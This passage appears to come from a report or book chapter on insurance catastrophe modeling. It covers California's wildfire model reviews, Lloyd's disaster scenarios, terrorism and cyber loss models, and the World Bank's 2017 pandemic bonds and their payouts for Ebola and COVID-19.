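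A model adviser at the California Department of Insurance reviews each model with its developer and members of the public who apply to take part. The first review, of Verisk's model, took five months and 13 meetings. The model simulates fires of more than 100 acres and estimates damage from flame length. The adviser varied the inputs for vegetation, building details and policy terms to check whether the results changed in reasonable ways, according to the department's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025).

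| Model | Outcome of the review |
|---|---|
| Verisk 4.0.0 | Completed July 24, 2025 |
| KCC 3.0 | Completed in 2025 |
| Moody's 2.0 | Completed in 2025 |
| Cotality 22.1 | Ended without a determination, May 30, 2025 |
| Cotality 25.1 | Review due to begin January 5, 2026; still open that April |

KCC's model was already used in rate filings in 24 other states, according to Insurance Journal. The California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025) and *Initiation of PRID Procedure* (2026) give the dates for Cotality, and the department's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* gives the later status. The adviser declined the older Cotality model, released in 2022, citing the requirement to use the best available science, including on measures that reduce fire risk.

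A completed review determines what information about the model an insurer must file, but it is not an approval. It lasts four years unless the developer makes a substantive change to the model. The insurer still has to justify its premiums. Insurers may also use a model that has not completed a review, including the old Cotality model, if they publicly supply whatever information the department requires.

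California also treats trade secrets differently from Florida. The required information stays confidential during the review but becomes public once an insurer files for a rate based on the model. In Wittasek's *The First PRID*, a fire engineer calls this a defensible bargain but notes that consumer groups can recover their costs only after a later rate case ends, so they may have to pay for months of expert work without knowing whether they will be reimbursed.

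In return for using a model, a home insurer generally has to sell more policies in areas with high fire risk. It can do this by bringing its share of homes there to 85% of its statewide share, so an insurer with 10% of the state's market would need to cover 8.5% of homes in those areas. It can instead increase its policies there by 5%, or take a similar number of customers from the state's insurer of last resort.

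Early results are disputed. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, counted 12,189 new policies promised since January 2025, while insurers had requested or received $571 million in rate increases under the new rules. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that only five of the ten companies seeking increases had promised to sell more, though some of the others said they already met the 85% standard. The insurance department called the count "incomplete and premature," and the group's own actuary said it was not an exact science, because it covers commitments rather than sales.

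The arrangement may not last. Claims Journal's *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* (2026) reports that the incoming commissioner, Jane Kim, wants to move wildfire cover out of ordinary home policies and into a state fund. Rodriguez (2026), in *California could shift $6 billion in wildfire premiums to public fund*, reports that the change could shift $6 billion in premiums. The fund would still need to estimate its losses, so the state could end up relying on the same models as the insurers it replaced.

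### Shared errors and targets

Suppose ten insurers each have a 10% chance of relying on a model that badly underestimates hurricane losses. If they use ten unrelated models, the chance that at least five of the models are badly wrong is about 0.2%. If they all use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all ten insurers are relying on a bad one. The expected number of insurers with a bad model is one in both cases, but a guaranty fund can charge nine healthy companies for the failure of one, while it has nobody to charge if all ten fail.

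Regulation can make models more alike. Florida requires accepted models to use the same hurricane record, so a flaw in the record affects all of them. Models have shared errors before. They understated risk by leaving out levee failure before Katrina and a magnitude 9 earthquake before Tohoku, while the five-year forecasts of all three main firms were too high. RMS had recommended its forecast to reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators as well as insurers, according to Clark's review in Risk Management. The same mistake could therefore raise both an insurer's reinsurance price and its capital requirement.

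A required figure also gives insurers a reason to manage the figure instead of the risk. The insurer in the example could return to its old score by buying the extra $260 million of reinsurance, which would bring the top of its cover to $760 million. A $1.2 billion hurricane rarer than 1 in 250 years would not affect either test, but the insurer would have to pay $540 million of the loss itself, more than all its capital. Switzerland reduces this problem by basing its requirement on the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

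Defenders of the models can reply that insurers also erred together before 1992, when most of the market accepted a maximum hurricane loss of $7 billion. The assumptions in a shared model are at least written down, so a rival firm or a regulator can challenge them. Capital rules also leave insurers room to disagree with a model. The NAIC lets an insurer combine models and use its own assumptions, and European supervisors expect an insurer to know its model's weaknesses. This defense is weaker for premiums in Florida, where the law forbids adjustments to model results. Even where adjustments are allowed, an insurer has little reason to raise its loss estimate voluntarily, because doing so also raises its capital requirement.

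### Florida's insurer failures since 2020

Six home insurers operating in Florida failed between February and September 2022: St. Johns, Avatar, Lighthouse, Southern Fidelity, Weston and FedNat. Florida is where bankruptcies caused by shared model underestimates should show, but an underestimate of the state's 1-in-100-year loss cannot explain these failures, because no hurricane made landfall there from 2019 through 2021 and all six insurers had failed before Hurricane Ian came ashore on September 28, 2022. Storms were still relevant, because several of the companies had also lost money in Louisiana, which Hurricane Ida struck in 2021.

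Lawsuits were a more important cause. Florida's insurance regulator calculated that the state had about 8% of the country's homeowners' claims in 2019 but 76% of the lawsuits over such claims. Reinsurance also became expensive, and Southern Fidelity could not buy enough for the 2022 season. *The 30th anniversary of hurricane Andrew* (2022), a review of home insurance markets, found that most states' markets had been fairly stable since 1992 but Florida's had not. It gave population growth, fraudulent claims and litigation costs as the most likely reasons.

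United Property & Casualty was already leaving the market when Hurricane Ian hit, and claims from the storm helped push it into insolvency in February 2023. There was no wave of insurer failures like the one after Andrew, although Ian cost insurers about three times as much in nominal dollars. Better modeling probably helped, but Florida's insurers also had far more reinsurance than in 1992 and could draw on the state catastrophe fund.

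The legislature responded in 2022 by creating a unit to monitor insurers' finances. The Commission helps choose the hurricanes for the unit's yearly stress tests. These tests could identify an insurer with too little cover for a large storm, but they would probably have missed most of the insurers that failed that year. That December, the legislature also ended the rule that made property insurers pay the homeowner's legal fees when the insurer lost in court.

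## Disaster scenarios and models of terrorism and cyber losses

Florida tests its insurers each year against a few chosen hurricanes. Lloyd's of London has run a similar exercise, the Realistic Disaster Scenarios, since 1995, and now uses it for terrorism and cyberattacks as well as storms. Terrorism and cyberattacks have far less historical data than hurricanes. Modelers have still built event sets for them, using lists of targets for terrorism and shared software for cyberattacks instead of storm tracks, and they rely on expert judgment for most of the event rates.

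### What a Lloyd's syndicate reports

Lloyd's is a market where dozens of syndicates, each with its own underwriters and capital, sell insurance. Several syndicates can take on parts of the same risk without knowing how much the whole market stands to lose. Verisk traces Lloyd's disaster scenarios to three events that caused large losses across the market: the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, Hurricane Andrew, and the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles. Asbestos and pollution claims were a greater threat to Lloyd's in those years, but liability scenarios were still not compulsory in 2019, according to Verisk, which sells software for running them.

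Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* now requires every syndicate to estimate its losses from nine kinds of natural disaster, from terrorism and from cyber events. More specialized scenarios, such as an aircraft collision, apply only to syndicates with enough exposure. Each syndicate also writes two scenarios of its own for accumulations of risk missing from the standard list. An underwriter worried about the failure of a widely used AI system could report it in one of these.

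One compulsory scenario is a flood in the Thames valley. *The Evolution in Disaster Scenarios at Lloyd's* (Maynard, 2017) describes heavy rain moving from west to east across southeast England and flooding 194 square kilometers, with damage in Oxford, Reading, Slough and Henley. The insurance industry loses £6.2 billion. The event lasts no more than 168 hours, a common limit for treating a flood as a single event under a reinsurance contract. Syndicates must also consider pollution, closed roads and airports, and claims from businesses whose suppliers have flooded. Maynard converts the loss to $9.7 billion, which implies about $1.56 to the pound. That is well above the 2017 rate, so the estimate was probably a few years old by then.

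A syndicate could estimate its loss by applying its market share to the £6.2 billion, but that is close to the shortcut reinsurers used before Andrew. Lloyd's *April 2004 Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2004) describes a fuller method that starts from the property inside the flooded area. The example below shows how an imaginary syndicate might apply it.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Aggregate: the most the syndicate would pay if the flood destroyed everything it insures there | £200 million |
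| Gross loss: what it expects to pay | £30 million |
| Recovered from reinsurers | £22 million |
| Paid to restore the reinsurance for the next event | £2 million |
| Final net loss | £10 million |

The 2004 instructions also required syndicates to name the reinsurers behind at least 90% of their expected recoveries and to forecast their cash flow. Lloyd's could then see whether many syndicates were relying on the same reinsurer, and whether any syndicate would run out of cash while waiting for reinsurers to pay.

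The scenario results limit how much insurance a syndicate can sell. Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) caps a syndicate's loss before reinsurance in any scenario at 80% of its required capital plus forecast profit, and its loss after reinsurance at 30%. If capital and profit total £40 million, the limits are £32 million and £12 million. The imaginary syndicate is within both, but 10% more business in the flooded area would raise its loss before reinsurance to £33 million, above the first limit. Syndicates with their own capital models are exempt from these limits for the two scenarios they design themselves, so the limits may not apply to the newest risks.

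### Scenarios compared with exceedance curves

A syndicate can calculate its loss from a flood scenario without knowing how often such a flood happens, so scenarios are useful for risks whose frequency is unknown. The calculation also shows how much exposure has accumulated, because the syndicate has to add up every policy the water would reach.

But one scenario covers only a small part of the risk. Suppose the Thames flood has a rate of 0.1% a year, and five other floods with the same rate would each cost the syndicate £30 million too. The syndicate's chance of losing £30 million to a flood is then about 1 in 167 a year. An exceedance curve includes all six floods, but the scenario includes only one. The syndicate could also drop its policies in Oxford and sell similar ones in York, which would reduce the loss it reports for the scenario but leave its risk about the same. Lalonde (2014)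 warns that managing around a few scenarios can create "a false sense of security." Clark made the same complaint about the probable maximum loss, but because it can hide a dangerous concentration of policies, whereas a scenario can hide any risk outside the concentration it describes.

Scenario writers also have to decide how severe to make each scenario. A presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011) gives the example of the early 2009 stress tests of American banks, whose "more adverse" case turned out to be too mild. A probabilistic model can sometimes help. After Lloyd's toughened its marine scenarios in 2016, it worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a model of severe shipping losses. In one of the new scenarios, a tanker collides with a cruise ship carrying 2,800 people. In the other, a cruise ship with 5,500 aboard sinks. According to the marine insurers' association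 IUMI, the project found both scenarios extreme but plausible.

Such a check doesn't help with an event nobody has written down. Lloyd's chairman said in an interview published by Fox News that before September 11, 2001, its worst cases were two jumbo jets colliding over a city and a hurricane on the American East Coast. The list therefore already included airliners crashing into a city, but according to Lloyd's *September 11*, underwriters had not imagined that aviation and fine art policies could suffer major claims at the same time as property and liability policies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also exposed accumulations that Lloyd's had not expected, and Lloyd's began work on a scenario about China and Taiwan, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's plots war games; won't miss Russia-Ukraine style risks again* (2022).

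Insurers can get ideas for disaster scenarios from near misses, without waiting for a disaster. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet almost landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where four full, fueled planes were waiting. Maynard reports that it came down to 58 feet and was five seconds from hitting one of them. About 1,000 people were aboard the five aircraft. The jet pulled up and nobody filed a claim, so the event would not appear in claims records. An insurer can still use it to ask how many of the planes the jet could have hit, whether other airports have longer queues, and how much the most expensive queue would cost.

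### Terrorism models

The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion, most of it on a site of about 16 acres. RMS initially thought the total might exceed $52 billion. Within about a year, both AIR and RMS were selling terrorism models.

A terrorism model has the same four modules as a hurricane model, but its event set comes from a list of targets. Seaquist (2002) explains in *AIR Terrorism Loss Estimation Model* how AIR built its model. AIR compiled a database of landmarks, from corporate headquarters to stadiums and courthouses. For each terrorist group, experts estimated how often it would attack, with which weapons, and against what kinds of target in which places. AIR then divided the estimated attack frequencies among individual buildings according to their "trophy value." If the experts expected one truck bomb against a commercial building in some city every 50 years,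 and one tower had 10% of the trophy value there, AIR would assign that tower a rate of one attack every 500 years.

AIR's experts used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's answers anonymously and can revise their own. AIR described the panel as having 100 years of combined counterterrorism experience, according to Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003). RMS used game theory to work out which targets an attacker would choose, but it also elicited judgments from senior US officials, Insurance Journal reported at the launch.

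The damage calculations had a much firmer basis than the event rates. Engineers know how blast pressure falls with distance, and the firm that worked with AIR had calibrated its methods in extensive field tests. They could also study the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people and cost insurers $145 million. In one AIR example, a bomb in a delivery truck in Midtown Manhattan damages 29 buildings and kills or disables 5,000 of the 80,000 people working nearby. An insurer could use this scenario to find out how many of those workers it covered, even if it doubted the event rates.

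Many specialists had little confidence in the rates and called predicting attacks "pure guesswork," according to PropertyCasualty360's *Catastrophe Modeling Software Has Evolved In The Age Of Terrorism* (2002), though others thought terrorist groups followed patterns that a modeler could use. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, says the attackers' intelligence and intent distinguish terrorism from other catastrophe risks. Unlike a hurricane, attackers can change their plans in response to protective measures.

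Suppose an attack on building A would do $10 billion of damage and one on building B $4 billion, and each has a 50% chance of success. A group that wants to do the most damage picks A, where the expected damage is $5 billion, compared with $2 billion at B. If new guards cut the chance of success at A to 15%, the expected damage there falls to $1.5 billion and the group switches to B. An insurer that set its prices from past attacks would then charge too much for A and nothing for B. Seaquist (2011), in *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11*, adds that the groups and their weapons change as well as their targets.

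### How RMS defended its attack rates

By 2013 the RMS model contained more than 90,000 simulated attacks of 35 types on 9,800 targets worldwide. In *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, RMS argues that it can estimate attack rates objectively because governments foil most plots and court records document the foiled ones.

The argument depends on large plots being more likely to fail, because each extra participant has friends and family who might talk. If, for illustration, each participant had a 20% chance of giving the plot away, a pair would stay undetected 64% of the time and a group of ten only 11% of the time. RMS doesn't publish its own percentages. It counted about 30 major American plots that led to convictions in the decade after 2001. The shoe bomber, the underwear bomber and the man who left a car bomb in Times Square all got past the authorities before the Boston Marathon bombing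 of 2013, but their bombs failed. RMS estimated how often such plots might have succeeded with better luck, and the result was close to its modeled rate.

This is better than a panel's opinion alone, but the sample is small. All three men were convicted, so they are probably among the 30. Three out of 30 is 10%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is 2% to 27%. RMS also made the comparison itself, and the model was already on the market.

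RMS also claims that attacks are less volatile than natural disasters, because any successful attack brings a crackdown that prevents a second. It says four hurricanes can hit Florida in one year, but a wave of successful attacks on the United States is extremely unlikely. But its own list of plots that British authorities failed to stop includes attacks on London transport on July 7 and July 21, 2005, two weeks apart. Police didn't prevent the second attack, which failed by luck because the bombs didn't explode properly.

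The strength of counterterrorism is an input to the RMS terrorism model. In 2011, RMS drew three exceedance curves, for weak, expected and strong counterterrorism. A buyer of the model therefore has to estimate future security budgets, and a list of past convictions provides little information about them.

### Why the US government took on part of the loss

After September 11, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism or charged heavily for it, and lenders worried about buildings without terrorism cover. RMS notes that the rating agency Fitch downgraded more than $4 billion of commercial mortgage securities for this reason. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with commercial policies. In return, the government pays most of their losses from a large attack, up to an industry total of $100 billion.

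Under the U.S. Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government paid 85% of losses above the deductible in 2013 and pays 80% under the 2019 renewal, which extended the program through 2027. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government charges nothing in advance, but it can recover some of its payments later through a surcharge on policyholders.

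Insurers wanted government help partly because the rates were uncertain. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, told Congress that the less confidence insurers have in an estimate, the less capital they will risk on it. Insurers also wanted help because terrorism risk is geographically concentrated. RMS put 76% of the average annual loss in five metropolitan areas, 41% of it in New York alone, so an insurer can't balance Manhattan against Nebraska as it might balance Florida hurricanes against Japanese earthquakes. Another argument for making the government pay is that it runs the counterterrorism services, and RMS describes terrorism cover as insurance against their failure.

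Critics replied that by 2013 the program had gone more than ten years without a claim, while the industry's surplus had doubled to about $600 billion. RMS answered with its largest simulated attacks, including a five-kiloton nuclear bomb in Chicago that would cause $530 billion in losses, nearly the whole surplus. But RMS also says that terrorism policies almost always exclude nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, so insurers would not owe most of the $323 billion in property damage. The other $207 billion supports RMS's answer better, because it is for workers' compensation, and state laws generally don't let insurers exclude such attacks from that coverage.

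Ten years without a claim doesn't prove much for the critics either. Eleven years without a large attack rule out only rates above about 27% a year, at 95% confidence. RMS reports that the standard deviation of the annual loss is almost six times the average, a little below the ratio of about seven in the four-event hurricane example. Error in the average is a larger problem than this variability, because the average could be several times too high or too low.

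### How cyber models map shared suppliers

Cyber insurance pays for lost income, data recovery, ransoms and legal costs after a computer failure or attack. One storm can't flood buildings in both Ohio and Osaka, but companies in both places may run the same software, so spreading policies around the world does little to prevent losses from accumulating in a single event.

Modeling firms such as CyberCube and Cyence start from an insurer's list of clients, with the revenue and industry of each. They work out which cloud providers, operating systems and other services each company uses, partly by scanning what is visible from the public internet. The event set consists of failures in technology that many of these companies share, such as a cloud provider going down or malicious software spreading through a flaw in a common program. For each event, the modeler needs a yearly rate, the number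 of companies affected and how long they are down.

For lost income, the insured loss at one company is roughly

Daily income × share of business stopped × (days down − waiting period)

up to the policy limit. Suppose 400 clients depend on one provider, each earns $1 million a day, half of its business stops, and the policy has a waiting period of 12 hours. A three-day outage costs the insurer $1.25 million per client, or $500 million in all. A ten-hour outage costs it nothing. Duration therefore matters as much as the supplier map, and it is much harder to look up.

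Even when a modeler assumes that an event happens, the loss can be very uncertain. In July 2017 Lloyd's and Cyence published a scenario in which hackers bring down a major cloud provider. For the extreme version, Maynard reports an expected loss of $53 billion and a range from $15 billion to $121 billion. These are losses to the whole economy, and the Lloyd's and Cyence report expected insurers to pay only about $8 billion of the $53 billion. Headlines often fail to distinguish economic losses from insured losses. The $3.5 trillion figure for a cyberattack in Global Reinsurance's *All realistic disaster scenarios articles* is also a loss to the world economy, and insurers would not owe most of it.

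Adding event rates introduces more disagreement. In 2023 Guy Carpenter used three firms' models to estimate losses for the global cyber market and got 1-in-200-year losses from about $16 billion to $33 billion. The market's yearly premiums were about $14 billion, so it would lose about one year's premiums at the low end and more than two years' at the high end. The highest estimate was roughly twice the lowest, whereas for the Florida homes that four hurricane modelers analyzed, the highest 1-in-100-year loss was only 31% above the lowest. The different return periods alone are unlikely to explain such a difference.

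Lloyd's itself is unsure which cyber scenarios syndicates should model. Syndicates told it that its four existing ones were no longer appropriate or relevant enough, according to Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*. Lloyd's began developing four new scenarios in late 2025 and asked syndicates to calculate both sets during 2026 so it could compare the losses.

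### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

On June 27, 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence sent out malicious software, later named NotPetya, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread within hours to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the drugmaker Merck and the shipping line Maersk, and permanently scrambled their files.

Three weeks later, Reuters reported Cyence's estimate that the attack had cost the world economy $850 million. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. PCS eventually put insured losses alone at more than $3 billion.

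About 90% of that insured loss fell on policies other than cyber insurance. Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under property policies. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning cover for a new kind of loss under policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Even with a good model, an insurer that modeled only its cyber policies would have missed nearly all of the loss. Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected the argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024. Lloyd's had told its syndicates in 2019 to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses.

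On July 19, 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers needed repairs by hand, and airlines canceled thousands of flights.

CyberCube estimated the insured loss from the outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, put direct losses at the largest American companies at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Beazley, a large cyber insurer at Lloyd's, said within days that the outage would not change its profit guidance, and later reported a record profit for 2024. This suggests that the estimates were not far too low, though a total of settled claims would be much better evidence than one insurer's profit across all its business.

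The outage was widespread but fairly cheap for insurers, which the formula above helps explain. Many companies were running again before or soon after their waiting periods ended. If the same machines had stayed down for a week, insurers would have paid many times more. CrowdStrike's engineers were also trying to fix the fault as fast as they could, whereas NotPetya's creators had designed it so that victims could not recover their files.

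### What claims data have replaced

Insurers now price everyday cyber losses largely from claims data rather than judgment. American insurers receive tens of thousands of cyber claims a year, mostly for ransomware, fraud and stolen data at individual companies, which is enough to price an ordinary policy much as they price car insurance. Cyber claims data go out of date faster than car accident data, because criminals change their methods when defenses improve.

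The CrowdStrike outage also let cyber modelers test part of the accumulation calculation. They could compare their lists of CrowdStrike customers with the companies whose computers crashed, and their assumed recovery times with the actual ones. Terrorism modelers have rarely had such an opportunity. Their blast calculations have been tested more than any part of a cyber model, but no large attack since 2001 has tested how well they predict the insured loss across an American business district.

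Claims data still contain very little information about the largest cyber events. NotPetya is the only case of destructive software that cost insurers billions, and it exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. The outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 ended within a day, so it provides little evidence about one lasting a week. Modelers estimate the rates of such events by judgment, informed by smaller incidents. If they rate a loss as a 1-in-200-year event but its true rate is 1 in 20 years, the chance of nine years without one is still 64%, compared with 96% if their estimate is right.

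An insurer can practice for an event whose rate it doesn't know. In May 2026 Britain's insurance regulator ran a three-week live exercise that included a systemic cyber event, releasing new details as the scenario unfolded. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) describes it as a "fire drill" rather than a validation of models. The regulator wanted to see how prepared firms were and how they responded. An insurer could learn, for example, that it takes days to find out which of its policies cover the event, which is useful to know even without an estimate of the event's probability.

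## The World Bank's pandemic bonds and pandemic models before COVID-19

In June 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds to pay for fighting epidemics in poor countries. AIR, the hurricane modeler, estimated the chance that investors would lose their money. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people, and they paid for COVID-19 only after it had been spreading for more than three months.

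AIR had slightly more history to work with than modelers of terrorism or cyberattacks do. Four influenza pandemics began in the century before the sale, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. If pandemics follow a Poisson process, that record is consistent with average rates from one every 92 years to one every 10 years. The death tolls varied even more, from a few hundred thousand in 2009 to tens of millions in 1918.

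### How the models worked

AIR's pandemic model followed the same steps as its hurricane model. Each entry in the event set was an outbreak of one disease that began in one place. Insurance Journal reported that the first version, released in 2013, covered only influenza and had more than 18,000 outbreaks, which could start anywhere and last for months or years. By 2016 AIR had added diseases such as Lassa fever, cholera and plague and calculated the effects in 24,000 municipalities, according to Verisk's *World Bank Selects AIR to Model the Innovative Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.

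An outbreak's spread depends mainly on its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If that number is 2, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If isolation and school closures lower it to 1.2, the tenth round has about six new cases. A modeler therefore has to make assumptions about how quickly governments will respond and how well people will comply.

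The model then needs the equivalent of a vulnerability function. AIR Worldwide's *AIR Pandemic Model* describes curves that give the chance of hospitalization or death by age and sex, adjusted for each country's general health and resources. The most detailed death estimates were for seven rich countries, according to Verisk's *AIR Pandemic Model*, and none of the seven could receive money from the World Bank's bonds.

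Errors in these inputs multiply. In a world of 7.8 billion people, a disease that infects 30% of them and kills 0.6% of those infected causes about 14 million deaths. If each percentage could be anywhere from half to double the modeler's estimate, the toll could range from 3.5 million to 56 million.

### The chance of a pandemic like COVID-19

Metabiota, a San Francisco firm that also modeled epidemics, estimated in 2017 that an influenza pandemic killing about 6 million people or more had a 1% chance of starting in any year. *Financing for pandemic preparedness* (Duran Fernandez et al., 2024) puts the death toll of COVID-19 at more than 14.9 million. Metabiota would have given an influenza pandemic of that size less than a 1% chance per year, but its estimate did not cover coronaviruses. One such pandemic would not refute even a model that did cover them.

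AIR's published figures for the bonds concern much smaller outbreaks. According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, AIR estimated a 4.92% chance per year that an influenza or coronavirus outbreak would cost holders of the safer bonds any money. The death threshold for those bonds was only 2,500 for a coronavirus, so the estimate doesn't show how likely AIR thought 15 million deaths were.

Insured losses are harder still to compare with the models. In October 2020 the investment consultant Frontier Advisors (2020) listed insured losses from COVID-19 at $50 billion to $150 billion, with a current figure of about $5 billion. AIR had built its model for life, health and disability insurers, but many of the largest COVID-19 claims came from closed businesses and canceled events. Those claims depended on government orders and policy wording, so an insurer could have predicted the number of deaths exactly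 and still missed them. In January 2021, for example, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that many business policies covered lockdown losses that insurers had refused to pay.

### Pandemic insurance for businesses

Metabiota also helped create insurance for the losses that AIR's model left out. In 2018 it began offering PathogenRx with the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Marsh, aimed at companies such as hotels and airlines that lose customers in an epidemic. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan list what a payment could depend on: a confirmed outbreak, numbers of infections and deaths, an index of public fear, and proof that the company had lost money. Madhav had worked on AIR's pandemic model before she joined Metabiota.

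Few businesses bought such cover before COVID-19. Clarke and Meusz, who worked on disaster finance at the Centre for Disaster Protection in London, write in *The future of pandemic financing* that insurers in rich countries had offered such policies "but no-one bought them." This slightly exaggerates, since the Wimbledon tennis championships had pandemic cover and collected more than £100 million after canceling in 2020. Clarke and Meusz thought the shortage of buyers had held the market back more than the difficulty of designing a product.

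But insurers could not have sold unlimited coverage, because a pandemic closes hotels in every country at once. Clarke and Meusz add that a government might keep businesses closed longer if it knew insurers would pay for the closure.

### The bonds and swaps of 2017

The World Bank became interested in pandemic insurance because donors responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, proposed arranging the money in advance, which led to the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. The facility had an insurance window that would pay for large epidemics that crossed borders, and a cash window from which a committee could spend donors' money at its discretion.

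Donors, mainly Japan and Germany, paid the premiums. Any payout would go as grants to members of the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries. Some investors bought bonds. Others signed swaps, contracts under which they received a premium and promised to pay if the conditions were met. The table combines terms from the World Bank (2017), the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Artemis.

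| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New influenza viruses, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Yearly interest on bonds | LIBOR (a benchmark rate) + 6.50% | LIBOR + 11.10% |
| AIR's estimated chance of any loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| AIR's expected loss, as a share of principal | 3.57% | 7.74% |
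| Most a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% of principal | All of it |

AIR's percentages are almost certainly annual. Applying them to the bonds and swaps together gives an expected payout of $21.4 million a year, close to the $20 million that the campaign group Global Health Advocates calculated.

Strong demand for the bonds lowered the interest the World Bank had to pay. Artemis reports that the Bank first offered investors in the riskier Class B bonds 12.25% to 13% above the benchmark and settled at 11.5%, slightly more than the bond's official margin. Pension funds bought 42% of Class B.

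### The conditions for payment

The bonds had a parametric trigger, a payment condition based on measured features of an event rather than on losses. An insurer that pays for actual losses has to wait for claims and check them, which can take months or years. With a parametric trigger, it can pay as soon as the measurements are available.

Kim told an audience in 2017 that for Ebola, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The 386-page prospectus required much more than a first case. Meenan counts seven conditions in *The future of pandemic financing*, and an outbreak had to meet all of them. The World Bank's fact sheet lists six for coronaviruses, and Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* reports another, that the outbreak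 had to affect at least one country eligible to borrow from the Bank.

| Condition | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 250 cases | Met | Met |
| At least 250 deaths in countries that can borrow from the Bank | Met by December 2018 | Met by February 2020 |
| At least 12 weeks since the start | Met in late October 2018 | Met on March 24, 2020 |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | Never met | Met around the end of February 2020 |
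| Laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases | Not an obstacle | Met |
| Growing number of cases | No determination by June 2019 | Met in the week from March 31, 2020 |
| At least one eligible country affected | Met | Met |

The 250 deaths were enough only for Class B. Class A required 2,500 deaths for a coronavirus, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.

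AIR calculated the growth condition each week from World Health Organization (WHO) reports, using data from that week and the next. Clarke and Meusz credit the World Bank with publishing full details of the trigger, but Madhav and colleagues say the data and methods needed to repeat the growth calculation were hard to find.

### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The government declared the Ebola outbreak in the country's northeast on August 1, 2018. By December, enough people had died to meet the death threshold for a 30% payout from Class B, or $45 million including the swaps. The official event report still set the payment at zero because the virus had not spread abroad, according to Artemis' *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger*.

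In June 2019 infected travelers crossed into Uganda. The death toll was then almost 1,400, enough for a 60% payout of $90 million, but the terms also required 20 deaths in a second country. Ugandan health workers stopped the virus quickly and only a few people died there, so there was no payout.

In July 2019 the World Bank (2019) announced $300 million of its own money for the response, about half of what the next plan was expected to cost. A $90 million payout from the bonds would therefore have covered only about 15% of the plan. The facility's separate cash window paid WHO and UNICEF $11.4 million for an earlier Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019.

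GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, which otherwise defends catastrophe bonds, concedes that "if any outbreak should trigger the bond, it would be this one." Madhav and colleagues reply that the bonds were meant for epidemics in several countries, so critics should have objected to that purpose instead of the trigger. They are right that the contract worked as written, but Congo needed nurses, vaccines and laboratories regardless of how many people died in Uganda.

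The designers may have relied too much on the previous disaster. The 2014 epidemic spread quickly through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and would easily have met the cross-border condition. Madhav and colleagues warn against building a trigger around the latest event, though they note that the facility also covered diseases that had never caused a large international epidemic.

### COVID-19

Under the bonds' terms, the COVID-19 outbreak began on December 31, 2019, when China reported a cluster of cases to WHO. By February 26 China had 2,715 deaths, and the next day Iran reported 26. China's deaths counted toward the trigger because the country could borrow from the World Bank, although it was too rich to receive any of the payout.

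Investors soon expected losses, and by March 2 some buyers were offering only 5 cents on the dollar for Class B bonds and 75 to 80 cents for Class A. The contract still required 12 weeks to pass, which took until March 24. AIR's first report, on April 9, found that the growth condition had not been met. Artemis suggests that the sharp fall in China's cases had pulled down the total for all borrowing countries, even as the virus was spreading in poorer ones.

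In its second report, dated April 16, AIR found that cases had been growing in the week from March 31. The facility received $63.34 million from the swaps on April 24 and $132.51 million from the bonds on May 15, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.

| | Principal | Share lost | Investors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A bonds | $225 million | 16.67% | $37.5 million |
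| Class A swaps | $50 million | 16.67% | $8.3 million |
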